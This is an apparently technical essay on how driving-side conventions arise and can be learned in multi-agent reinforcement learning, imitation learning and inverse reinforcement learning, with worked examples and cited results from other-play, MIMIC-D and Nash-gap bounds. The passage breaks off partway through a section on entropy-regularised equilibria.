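In these games, an agent picks a side directly. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, asked whether road rules would also emerge among simulated cars that had to steer and accelerate. A car gained 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with smaller penalties for abrupt control and slow progress. Each car sensed its surroundings through simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions. The researchers deleted some readings at random to imitate poor visibility.

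One rule that emerged was to keep to one side of the road. In the experiment on lanes, cars could choose how far to travel from the centre line. When there were few cars at a four-way crossing, they moved as if around a roundabout, but when there were more, they kept to two lanes, both on the same side of the road. In the version with eight cars, this was the right-hand side.

Deleting a quarter or half of the lidar readings made the cars follow lanes more consistently, but deleting three quarters made training work poorly. A car with a full view can dodge oncoming traffic wherever it appears, so it gains less from traffic keeping to predictable positions than a car with a partial view does.

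The reward had no term that favoured the right. If the crossing is symmetrical, a policy of driving on the right and its mirror image on the left earn the same reward. Pal and colleagues call the choice of side arbitrary, though they suggest that this kind of training could replace hand-written road rules. That seems plausible for rules that improve traffic in any country, such as keeping to a lane or leaving a safe distance. But such a simulator cannot teach agents which side a country drives on, because its rewards don't depend on the country.

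Their traffic lights had the same ambiguity. The cars received each signal as a number rather than a colour, so a car from one run could stop at a signal that a car from another run would drive through. Before plotting the results, the researchers had to watch every trained policy to work out which number it treated as red.

### Cross-play

In self-play, agents learn only from games with copies of themselves or with each other, and they are usually scored on games with those same partners. Suppose one training run ends with every car on the right and another with every car on the left. Each run has an average loss of 0, the best possible score, but if a car from one run meets a car from the other, both lose c.

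Cross-play tests agents by pairing them with partners from separate training runs. If each run is equally likely to settle on either side, half of the cross-play pairs collide and the average loss is c/2, the same as for untrained drivers who choose a side by coin toss. Training eliminates collisions within a run but doesn't make collisions between runs any less likely, and more training would only strengthen each run's habit. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw this in a traffic simulation, where 20 training runs split between left-hand and right-hand conventions and agents earned less when moved to a group that used the other convention.

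Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how large the gap can be in a more complicated game. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practising together first. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Twelve agents trained by a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own training partners, but 2.52 with one another.

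The agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Each code worked well between agents that had learned it together, just as driving on either side of the road works when everyone uses the same side.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed a change to self-play called other-play. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping the colours red and blue is a symmetry. Each player receives a different random relabelling in every training game, so a code such as "red means discard" fails and the agents have to find strategies that work despite the relabelling.

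Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from all the symmetries of the game.

The simplest example in "Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination has ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine better levers, but separate runs choose different ones, so two agents from different runs earn only 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. Other-play agents choose the tenth lever because its reward distinguishes it from the others however the levers are labelled, and they earn 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way.

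The driving game has no tenth lever. Its only symmetries are to leave the sides alone or to swap them. If Driver 1 keeps right with probability p and Driver 2 with probability q, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) when the labels stay as they are, and with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q when Driver 2's labels are swapped. Other-play gives each case a weight of one half:

½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = ½.

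The terms in brackets cover all four combinations of sides, so they add up to 1 whatever p and q are. Every policy therefore matches exactly half the time and has an expected loss of c/2. The gradient is also zero, because c(2q − 1) from the unswapped games cancels −c(2q − 1) from the swapped ones. Other-play thus removes self-play's accidental preference for one side without replacing it.

No other training method that treats the two labels alike can do better. Let r be the probability that a driver from a new training run keeps right. Swapping "left" and "right" in the cost table should then produce a driver who keeps left with probability r. But the swapped table is identical to the original, and drivers trained on the original keep left with probability 1 − r. So r must be one half, and two drivers from independent runs match half the time. A method can do better only if it uses information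 from outside the table, such as the names of the sides or a record of what other drivers did.

Other-play becomes useful again when the road offers a less ambiguous option. Suppose two cars can also pass safely if both slow to walking pace, with each driver losing 10 in time, but a slow car still collides with a fast one. With c = 100, self-play never settles on crawling if it finds the best joint policy, because drivers who agree on a side lose nothing. Other-play settles on crawling because a loss of 10 is smaller than the expected loss of 50 from guessing a side. Two cars trained separately by other-play would then pass each other safely, but neither would be safe among local drivers who keep right at full speed, because other-play prepares an agent for partners trained in the same way.

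Even a small difference between the sides can have a similar effect. If keeping left costs an extra 2, swapping the sides changes the game, so the swap is no longer a symmetry and other-play becomes ordinary self-play. The best joint policy is now for both drivers to keep right. Two companies whose training finds that policy would build cars that are compatible with each other, and both would drive into oncoming traffic in Britain. (Their training might not find it, since gradient ascent from a random start still ends on the left 48 per cent of the time.)

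### Results in Hanabi

Players have more to guide their choices in Hanabi than in the driving game, because the cards limit which moves are sensible. Hu and colleagues tested other-play both alone and with an extra training task, in which an agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score in cross-play |
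|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have almost identical scores with training partners, so those scores would not have helped anyone choose among them. Card prediction improved cross-play slightly more than other-play did, probably because it encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards instead of private codes. A driver choosing between two equally good sides has no comparable facts to rely on.

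Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with both additions and 9.15 with an existing self-play agent. The first agent did better in 15 of the 20 paired comparisons and tied in two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used for training. The test was small, and none of the players were experts, but it shows that an agent can score well in cross-play and still do badly with people.

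Other approaches did not raise cross-play scores much. One trained a whole population of agents together, which in the driving game would put more cars on the same arbitrary side. Another used levels of reasoning, where each agent learns the best response to an agent one level below it. If the lowest level picks a side at random, the next level has an expected loss of c/2 on either side and no reason to prefer one. Lewis described this regress, and adding levels does not end it.

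### Meeting the same driver again

Repeated meetings give two drivers something they can use to choose a side. Suppose that they pick at random until they match and then keep to that side. They match on the first try with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4, and on the kth with probability (1/2)ᵏ. The average number of tries is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2.

On average, the two drivers mismatch once before their first match, and each loses c. About one pair in 1,000 still hasn't matched after ten tries. The drivers don't need names for the sides because both remember the same successful meeting and can repeat what they did.

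The agents could do better if something distinguished them. On a hill, they could each pick a side at random once and then, if they failed to match, the uphill driver could switch while the downhill driver stayed. They would always match by the second meeting, so the average would fall to 1.5 tries. But the opposite rule, in which the downhill driver switches, would work equally well. If one training run adopts the first rule and another adopts the second, a pair from the two runs that fails to match at first will either both switch or both stay every time, and will never match.

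Other-play cannot choose between these rules, because both treat left and right alike and earn the same reward. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that such ties prevent other-play from being optimal when designers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. They added a tie-breaking step and proved that the extended method is optimal for that problem. They did not consider this a full solution, because zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, and they concluded that the problem needed a different definition.

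Drivers also have little opportunity to practise together, since most of those they meet are strangers and each failed attempt is a head-on collision. A newcomer can find out more safely which side local drivers use by watching them from the pavement.

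## Copying what drivers do

A newcomer who watches from the pavement does not need to know what drivers want. Behavioural cloning works from demonstrations alone.

### A single meeting

The standard form of behavioural cloning, which Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. With a finite list of situations, this amounts to copying frequencies:

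π(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

where N(s) is how often situation s occurs in the data and N(s, a) is how often a driver in that situation took action a.

A single meeting presents only one situation, so if 90 of 100 recorded cars kept right, the cloned driver keeps right with probability 0.9. With c = 100 and 90 per cent of the population on the right, this driver loses 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 per meeting on average. A driver who always takes the more common side loses only 10 on average, so the newcomer should copy the majority rather than match the proportions.

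Watching a few cars is usually enough to pick the right side. A newcomer who copies a single car picks the wrong side with probability 10 per cent. Following the majority of three cars reduces this to 2.8 per cent, and following the majority of five reduces it to 0.9 per cent. The expected losses are 18, 12.2 and 10.7 respectively, compared with 50 for a newcomer who guesses.

The learner does not need to know the cost of a collision, or even that collisions are bad.

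### Longer drives

On a real road, a driver makes thousands of small steering choices, and each one affects the situation the driver faces next. A cloned driver who steers slightly wrong may end up with a wheel over the centre line. Careful drivers are rarely in that position, so the demonstrations contain little about how to recover, and the cloned driver's next choice is more likely to be wrong too.

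If a cloned driver makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers, its chance of being in trouble by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. On average, it spends 4.9 steps in trouble during a 100-step drive and 18.8 during a 200-step drive, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time in trouble. If the driver could recover after a single step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

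A general bound has the same form. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, use the value gap, which is the most that any player loses when everyone follows the learned policies instead of the experts'. For n players it satisfies

value gap ≤ nε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the cloning error. Each player's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and expert action probabilities, averaged over the situations the experts visit, and ε is the largest of these errors. The discount factor γ makes a reward count for less the later it comes, so 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the drive. At γ = 0.99 that length is 100 steps, and its square is 10,000.

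### Demonstrations from both sides

So far, all the demonstrations have come from one convention. A company might instead pool recordings from Britain and France. Let half of the recorded drivers keep 1.5 metres to the left of the centre line and half 1.5 metres to the right. A common way to train a policy that outputs a position is to minimise the squared error. If the policy outputs x metres to the right, its average squared error is

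½(x − 1.5)² + ½(x + 1.5)² = x² + 2.25.

The error is smallest at x = 0, in the middle of the road, where it is 2.25, compared with 4.5 at either position where people actually drove. Two cloned drivers who meet will therefore both be in the middle and always collide, which is worse than choosing sides by coin toss. Researchers call this mode averaging, where a mode is one of several distinct ways of doing a task.

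An uneven mixture can also cause collisions. If a share p of the demonstrations keeps right, the policy drives 1.5(2p − 1) metres to the right of the centre line. At p = 0.7, that is 0.6 metres. Two oncoming cars, each 1.8 metres wide, would have their centres 1.2 metres apart and overlap by 0.6 metres. They clear each other only if p is above 0.8.

A policy can avoid driving down the middle of the road by learning a probability for each side and picking a side at random according to those probabilities. Each driver then keeps left half the time and right half the time, as in the data. But in the demonstrations, both drivers in a meeting kept left or both kept right. Cloned drivers who pick independently collide in half of their meetings.

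The drivers need a shared variable, z, that says which convention is in force. The probability of a pair of actions is then

P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(z) π₁(a₁ | z) π₂(a₂ | z),

with the sum running over the two conventions. Once z is fixed, the drivers can choose separately and still match. The simplest z is the country, which the company could attach to every recording and give the policy as an extra input. It does not help if each car draws its own z at random, because the two cars may draw different values.

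### MIMIC-D

When the data carry no such label, agents may still be able to agree by watching each other. Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MIMIC-D* with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into samples that resemble their training data. During training, the method adds noise to the path an agent followed in a demonstration, and a network learns to recover the original path from the noisy one and the agent's observations. To act, an agent starts with pure noise and removes it in stages until a path remains. Different starting noise can produce a path on a different side, so the model does not have to average the two sides.

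Each agent has its own network and does not communicate with the others. It plans a path, follows only the first part, then observes again and replans.

In one task, called Swap, two agents had to pass each other and an obstacle in the middle. The results for 100 runs were:

| Method | Runs with a collision between agents | Runs that hit the obstacle | Runs with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 18 | 98 | 98 |
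| Multi-agent adversarial imitation | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Diffusion, other agent not visible | 52 | 1 | 52 |
| MIMIC-D | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Behavioural cloning averaged the demonstrated paths and went through the obstacle, much as the cloned drivers above went down the middle of the road. The diffusion agents that could not see each other avoided the obstacle but collided in about half of the runs, as expected if they chose sides independently. Checking each agent separately would not have revealed these collisions, because each imitated its own demonstrator well. On a measure of the distance between generated and demonstrated paths, where lower is better, they scored 1.20 and 1.74, against 1.50 and 1.24 for MIMIC-D.

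Dong and colleagues credit part of the coordination to joint training, in which they add the agents' losses together, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference. Each agent has its own parameters, so adding another agent's loss doesn't change its gradient. The diffusion agents that could not see each other were also trained on a summed loss. MIMIC-D added the ability to see the other agent, whose position can serve as z once one of them has started to move to a side.

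In a harder task, two simulated robot arms had to lift a pot and carry it around an obstacle, passing it on either side. With 50 demonstrations for each side, MIMIC-D lifted the pot in 18 of 20 runs and finished the task in 15. The other methods never finished it. MIMIC-D also succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with real arms and a basket in a fixed starting place, using eight demonstrations for each side. The arms sometimes set off in opposite directions and moved to the same side only after replanning.

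Cars have less time than the robot arms to settle on a side. Two cars 100 metres apart, each travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, meet in two seconds. The arms had also trained on the same demonstrations as their partners, so their success does not show that they could coordinate with a stranger. Even if a car could do so, negotiating a side at every meeting would make it less predictable than a car that always keeps to the side used in that country.

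### Adversarial imitation

Multi-agent adversarial imitation, which did worst in the Swap task, is an older method. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extending a method that Ho and Ermon had published for single agents in 2016. It aims to match the situations that agents get into as well as their actions. The quantity it matches is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there:

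ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), with the sum over all steps t.

Training works as follows:

1. All the agents act together in a simulator, each with its own policy.
2. For each agent, a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell that agent's situations and actions from those of the expert it should imitate.
3. Each agent earns more reward for behaviour that its discriminator classes as the expert's, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy accordingly.
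4. The cycle repeats until the discriminators can no longer tell agents and experts apart.

In the one-shot driving game, the best possible discriminator outputs the experts' frequency for an action divided by the sum of the experts' and the learner's frequencies. If the experts always keep right and the learner does so half the time, the output is 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3 for the right and 0 for the left. The learner therefore gets a higher reward for keeping right and shifts toward it. Once it always keeps right, the output for the right is ½, and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the experts.

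Practice in a simulator also helps with mistakes that build up over a long drive. A car that drifts over the centre line enters situations that are rare in the demonstrations. The discriminator detects these situations and the reward falls, so the policy can learn to steer back or avoid drifting, whereas behavioural cloning gets no such feedback.

Song and colleagues wrote that single-agent inverse reinforcement learning does not carry over to games, partly because games can have multiple equilibria. Their framework uses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which is the most random one.

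With the actual payoffs of the driving game, that rule would select the wrong equilibrium, in which drivers toss a coin, because it has the highest possible entropy. Always keeping right and always keeping left both have an entropy of 0. The algorithm avoids this problem because its reward comes from the discriminators, not the actual payoffs. If the demonstrators kept right, the discriminators give a higher reward for keeping right.

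Mixed demonstrations remain a problem. In a single meeting, a discriminator that receives only one driver's action cannot distinguish drivers who toss coins independently from pairs who choose the same side, because left and right are equally common in both cases. Over several steps, the situation includes the other car's position, so a discriminator could in principle detect a mismatch, but this evidently failed in Swap. Dong and colleagues say that adversarial imitation is prone to mode collapse, in which a policy reproduces only one of the demonstrated behaviours. However, they ran the older method as a baseline for their own, and Song and colleagues had found that it came close to expert performance in simulated particle and robot-control tasks.

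### What right-hand traffic never shows

Even a perfect recording from a country where everyone keeps right contains no oncoming driver on the left, so it doesn't show how drivers respond to one. N(s) is 0 for that situation, and the version of cloning that Freihaut and colleagues analyse picks an action at random. A neural network would give a more definite output, but the demonstrations would not have determined it.

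Theorists study the consequences with the Nash gap, the most that any one player could gain by deviating from a learned set of policies:

Nash gap = max over players i of [Vᵢ(best response to the others) − Vᵢ(learned policy)].

Vᵢ is player i's expected total reward, and the other players follow their learned policies in both terms. The gap is 0 exactly when the learned policies form a Nash equilibrium.

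A few pairs of cloned drivers show that the value gap measures something else. In these examples, the local drivers always keep right and c is 100.

| Both cloned drivers | Value gap | Nash gap | Loss on meeting a local driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep right 90 per cent of the time | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always keep left | 0 | 0 | 100 |

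In the second row, each driver loses 18 on average and could cut that to 10 by always keeping right, so the Nash gap is 8. Two drivers who always keep left have no gap of either kind, yet each would hit every local driver they met. A small Nash gap shows that the learned policies are nearly best responses to each other, but not that they follow the local convention. Checking that requires comparing the policies with the demonstrations or testing them against local drivers.

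### When a perfect copy is exploitable

If only collisions reduce a driver's payoff, situations missing from the demonstrations cannot create a Nash gap. Drivers who copy the demonstrations perfectly never collide, so none of them can gain by deviating. Even when the copying is imperfect, the Nash gap in this version of the game cannot exceed the value gap, because the experts already get the best possible result.

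But drivers also want to save time. Suppose a road has ten stretches, with an oncoming car on each, and a driver can pull out onto the wrong side to pass slow traffic. Local drivers would respond by braking in their lane and blocking the way, which would lower that driver's payoff by 20. Nobody pulls out, so the demonstrations never show this response. Cloned drivers behave like the locals in every recorded situation, but when a car comes at them on their own side, they swerve onto the verge. Pulling out against cloned drivers therefore raises the payoff by 5 on each stretch, so the Nash gap is 50 over ten stretches and would be 100 over twenty.

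Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, proved that a learner can copy an expert perfectly in the situations the expert visits and still give bad recommendations elsewhere. The learner in their study is a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to several agents. The regret gap is how much more an agent could gain by ignoring the learner's recommendations than by ignoring the expert's. They constructed a game in which the learner's occupancy measure (how often each situation and action occurs) is identical to the expert's, yet the regret gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. This happens because one agent's deviation leads to a situation that the expert never visits, where the learner's recommendations can be arbitrarily bad.

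Bergerault and colleagues showed that the Nash gap is 0 if the experts visit every situation with positive probability and the learner exactly matches both their situations and their actions. Neither condition is enough alone. In one of their examples, the learner visits all three situations as often as the experts do but takes different actions, and receives −1 per step while the experts average 2/3. A record of where cars were can therefore be inadequate if it omits what the drivers did.

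### How much data it takes

Real data are finite, and some situations are rare without being absent. For two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Freihaut and colleagues proved that behavioural cloning from N recorded trajectories has, with high probability,

Nash gap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(|S| |A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N),

where |S| is the number of situations, |A| is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The concentrability coefficient C compares how often a situation arises when someone exploits the cloned players with how often it arises in the data. If cars on the wrong side make up one in ten situations under exploitation but one in 10,000 in the recordings, that ratio is 1,000. Since the bound shrinks only with the square root of N, making up for a factor of 1,000 takes a million times as many recordings.

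If the situation never occurs in the data, C can be infinite. Freihaut and colleagues constructed, for any algorithm that has only a fixed set of demonstrations, a game in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), however large the set is. This holds even if the algorithm is also given an exact model of how actions change the situation.

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, later found that a finite C at the experts' equilibrium is not enough either. In their three-situation example, the second player chooses between a safe situation, worth 0 to both players, and a contest that a skilled first player would win. Expert second players never enter the contest, so the data do not show how the first player should play it. Entering may therefore benefit the second player when the first player is cloned from these data. The impatient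 driver is a similar case, because only the locals' response, which was never recorded, had kept that driver in lane.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on C_max, the largest coefficient over all policies, including deviations that a real expert would punish. To reduce the Nash gap to ε, any method that relies on fixed data needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations in the worst case, and behavioural cloning needs at most on the order of C_max²/ε². No other method using the same recordings can therefore improve on cloning's worst-case dependence on ε.

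These results matter most when other drivers adapt to the cloned ones. If people keep driving as they did in the recordings, a single cloned car that makes few mistakes will seldom leave the recorded situations, though it still has no reliable response to a tourist who drives on the wrong side of the road. With a large fleet, people would have time to discover that the cloned cars always give way, and to adapt.

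### Does a dominant strategy help?

Bergerault and colleagues found one case in which a small cloning error does guarantee a small Nash gap. A strategy is dominant if it is a best response whatever the other players do. If every expert plays a dominant strategy, then

Nash gap ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)².

The driving game does not meet this condition, because a side is dominant only if the surcharge on the other side exceeds the cost of a collision.

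The more general bound adds a term to the numerator, giving (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1 − γ)². Here δ(ε) measures how far a player's best response can move from the expert's policy when the others' policies are off by ε. (It is unrelated to the failure probability δ above.) In a single meeting with experts who always keep right, the best response doesn't change until the other driver keeps left half the time, which corresponds to ε = 1. For smaller ε, δ(ε) is 0, so the guarantee for dominant strategies holds even though neither keeping left nor keeping right is dominant.

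For example, suppose both cloned drivers keep right 95 per cent of the time and c is 1. The cloning error is 0.1, because each of the two action probabilities is off by 0.05. The bound is 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Each driver loses 0.095 and could reduce that to 0.05, so the true Nash gap is 0.045.

This does not extend to longer drives, as the example of the impatient driver shows. The cloned cars match the locals in every recorded situation, so their cloning error is 0, but the best response to them has changed from staying in lane to pulling out. So δ(0) takes its largest value, 2, and the bound exceeds any possible Nash gap.

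### Asking and generalising

A company could fill the gaps by asking an expert, for example by putting a car on the wrong side in a simulator and recording how a local driver responds. MURMAIL, Freihaut and colleagues' first algorithm for this that needed no outside help in finding best responses, searches for situations where the learner and the expert disagree most. Its guarantee of a Nash gap of at most ε requires on the order of 1/ε⁸ questions, so halving ε multiplies the number of questions by 256. The same guarantee for their later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, requires on the order of 1/ε² questions, so halving ε multiplies the number by four.

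BLADES, Tang and colleagues' method for a learner that can question an expert, limits the regret gap to the order of εuH, where ε is the learning error and H is the length of the drive. The constant u is the largest loss that one agent's deviation at a single step can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Tang, Swamy and colleagues explain in a workshop version of *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that a small u rules out a "car crash" from which even the expert could not recover. On a road, such a crash is the event to worry about. In the worst case, u is proportional to H, so the limit grows with the square of H.

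A learner can also fill gaps by treating similar situations alike. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes situations and actions by a set of features and replaces C_max with a coefficient that compares features. This coefficient is never larger than C_max and can be finite when C_max is infinite. A policy that has learned to brake for a stopped lorry might also brake for an oncoming car in its lane if the features record only the distance to the obstacle and how fast that distance is shrinking.

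The features must not be too coarse. Viano and colleagues point out that giving every situation the same features minimises the coefficient but leaves the policy unable to represent sensible behaviour. In the driving game, a feature that records a car's distance from the centre line but not which side it is on would make left and right indistinguishable. The learner could then generalise from one side of the road to the other, but it could not learn which side to drive on.

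## What rewards can be inferred from drivers on one side

Inverse reinforcement learning seeks a reward that explains recorded driving, instead of copying the driving. A learner that knew drivers keep right to avoid oncoming cars could work out what to do in unrecorded situations, such as meeting a car on the wrong side. But a recording of a convention depends on two unknowns, the drivers' reward and the equilibrium they play, and different combinations of the two produce the same recording.

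### A reward with two weights

Suppose that each driver's reward for a meeting is

R = w₁ × (1 if the two drivers match, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 if this driver keeps right, otherwise 0).

The weight w₁ measures how much the driver cares about avoiding a collision, and w₂ measures how much the driver prefers the right, whether from habit, the position of the steering wheel or fear of a fine. The earlier table of losses, with a loss c for a mismatch and an extra loss d for keeping left, gives the same reward with w₁ = c and w₂ = d, apart from a constant.

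In a country where everyone keeps right, a driver who also keeps right earns w₁ + w₂, and one who keeps left earns 0. Keeping right is therefore a best response whenever w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. Many different drivers pass that test:

| w₁ | w₂ | What the driver wants | Best side where everyone keeps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | To avoid collisions | Left |
| 0 | 1 | To be on the right | Right |
| 2 | −1 | To avoid collisions and, if possible, be on the left | Left |
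| −1 | 2 | To be on the right and to collide | Right |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | Either |

The last row is an old problem for IRL. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) notes at the outset that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour look rational. A learner can rule out that row by requiring a nonzero weight, but the other four remain, and two of them would send a car into oncoming traffic in Britain. Recording a million more cars in the same country would not help, because each car satisfies the same inequality.

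Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any driver's choice, so only the direction of the pair (w₁, w₂) matters. Data from drivers who keep right are consistent with half of all possible directions of this pair.

### A second country

Suppose that the learner also watches a country where everyone keeps left. A driver there earns w₁ by keeping left and w₂ by keeping right, so keeping left is a best response when w₁ ≥ w₂. If drivers in both countries have the same reward, both inequalities must hold, which gives

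w₁ ≥ |w₂|.

This leaves a quarter of all directions. It rules out drivers who only want to be on the right and drivers who want to collide. Drivers must care about matching at least as much as they care about the side. The same condition kept the left-hand convention stable when d was below c.

Econometricians face a similar problem when they infer preferences from market data. According to Waugh and colleagues, they typically combine sales figures and product features with an assumption about how firms set prices, and estimate or bound what consumers value. Similar markets that have settled on different equilibria can provide extra information, as the two countries do here. If the learner pools equal numbers of recordings from each country, half of all drivers keep right. If drivers chose by taste alone, and tastes were distributed the same way in both countries, one driver's side would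 not help predict the next driver's, and half of all meetings would be mismatches. None are, so drivers must be responding to each other.

The weak point is the assumption that both countries share a reward. If the British liked driving on the left and the French liked driving on the right, w₁ = 0 would fit both sets of recordings. Sweden in 1967 seems a better test because the same people drove on both sides within one weekend, but the law changed at the same moment. Let f be the expected fine for driving on the illegal side, and let w₂ now exclude fines. A Swedish driver had reason to keep left on the Saturday if w₁ + f ≥ w₂, and to keep right on the Sunday if w₁ + f ≥ −w₂. A large enough fine satisfies both conditions even when w₁ = 0, so fear of fines alone could explain the driving on both days. The Samoans who ignored the seat-belt law but changed sides overnight make that explanation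 less likely, though we cannot rule it out from a record of which side people used.

### Different situations in one country

Recordings from a single country can separate the two weights if they cover more than one kind of situation. Suppose a lorry is parked in the right-hand lane and a driver can save t seconds by pulling out to pass it. If both weights are also measured in seconds, pulling out is worthwhile on an empty road if t is greater than w₂, but with a car coming the other way, only if t is greater than w₁ + w₂.

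If drivers on an empty road pull out whenever they would save more than two seconds, w₂ is 2. If they won't pull out in front of an oncoming car even to save ten minutes, w₁ + w₂ is at least 600, so w₁ is at least 598. Observing drivers in this one country gives a better estimate of the reward than observing drivers in the two countries above, because the lorry gave drivers a reason to use the side they normally avoid.

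With w₁ = 598 and w₂ = 2, keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria, so the learner could not determine from the weights alone which side to use in a new country.

### The feasible reward set

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study all the reward functions that make an observed equilibrium rational. This is the feasible reward set. A reward belongs to it if, for every player i, every situation s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

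Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

Here Vᵢ is player i's expected total reward, πᵢ is that player's observed policy and π₋ᵢ stands for the observed policies of everyone else.

The two-weight reward was already a strong assumption. Without it, a driver's reward for a single meeting is a table of four numbers, one for each combination of sides. Data from drivers who keep right require only that keeping right be at least as rewarding as keeping left when the other driver keeps right. As Freihaut and Ramponi point out, such data don't restrict the rewards for meeting a driver who keeps left.

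They illustrate the consequences with a version of the stag hunt in which the learner sees both hunters hunt stag. The February 2025 version of the paper gives two rewards that fit this observation. Each cell lists player 1's reward first.

| Outcome | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 hunts stag, player 2 hunts hare | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 hunts hare, player 2 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
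| Both hunt hare | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under reward A, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Under reward B, if one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare, neither gains by changing alone. In the original stag hunt, the lone stag hunter would do better by switching to hare, so agents trained on reward B could learn a pattern that is not an equilibrium of that game.

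The driving game has a version of reward B. With w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, keeping right ties with keeping left as a best response to right-keeping drivers, so the reward is feasible. When two drivers meet head-on, the one on the left gets 0 and would still get 0 by moving right, while the one on the right gets 1 and would get −1 by moving left. Neither gains by switching, so a collision is an equilibrium under a reward that a learner can infer from traffic without collisions.

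Freihaut and Ramponi prove that training on a feasible reward can produce policies with a large Nash gap (the most that one player could gain by deviating). In the game they construct, the first joint choice determines the state that the players enter next, and the gap can be of order 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the game. The result holds even if the learner knows the observed equilibrium exactly, so the cause is missing information about other equilibria, not a shortage of data.

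They then propose a stricter definition, which admits only rewards that support every equilibrium of the original game. For the driving game this works very well. Both drivers keeping right gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, both keeping left gives w₁ ≥ w₂, and tossing a coin is an equilibrium only if the two sides are equally good against a coin-tosser, which gives w₂ = 0. What remains is a wish to match and no preference for a side. (The published definition has a strict inequality, which no randomised equilibrium can satisfy, since a player who randomises must be indifferent. This calculation allows equality.)

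But an observer cannot see every equilibrium of a country's traffic, because its drivers play only one. Freihaut and Ramponi also note that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games, and they propose a different remedy.

### Whether noise leaves only one equilibrium

The remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to each player's reward. A player then chooses better actions more often but still sometimes chooses worse ones. The resulting equilibrium, called a quantal response equilibrium, is a common model of people who make mistakes but make serious ones less often. According to the paper's abstract, regularised games "yield a unique equilibrium while preserving strategic incentives". If that were true in general, a learner would only need to infer the reward.

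The driving game is small enough to check. If the other driver keeps right with probability p, keeping right is better than keeping left by c(2p − 1). Let β measure how precisely drivers choose the better side. It is 1/λ, where λ is the size of the randomness bonus. A driver then keeps right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βc(2p − 1))). In equilibrium both drivers must have the same probability, so

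p = 1/(1 + exp(−βc(2p − 1))).

The equation always has the solution p = ½, where drivers choose a side by coin toss. The slope of the right-hand side at that point is βc/2. If this slope is greater than 1, the equation has two more solutions, one on each side of ½; otherwise, it has no others.

| βc | Equilibrium probabilities of keeping right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 |
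| 4 | 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.00005, 0.50, 0.99995 |

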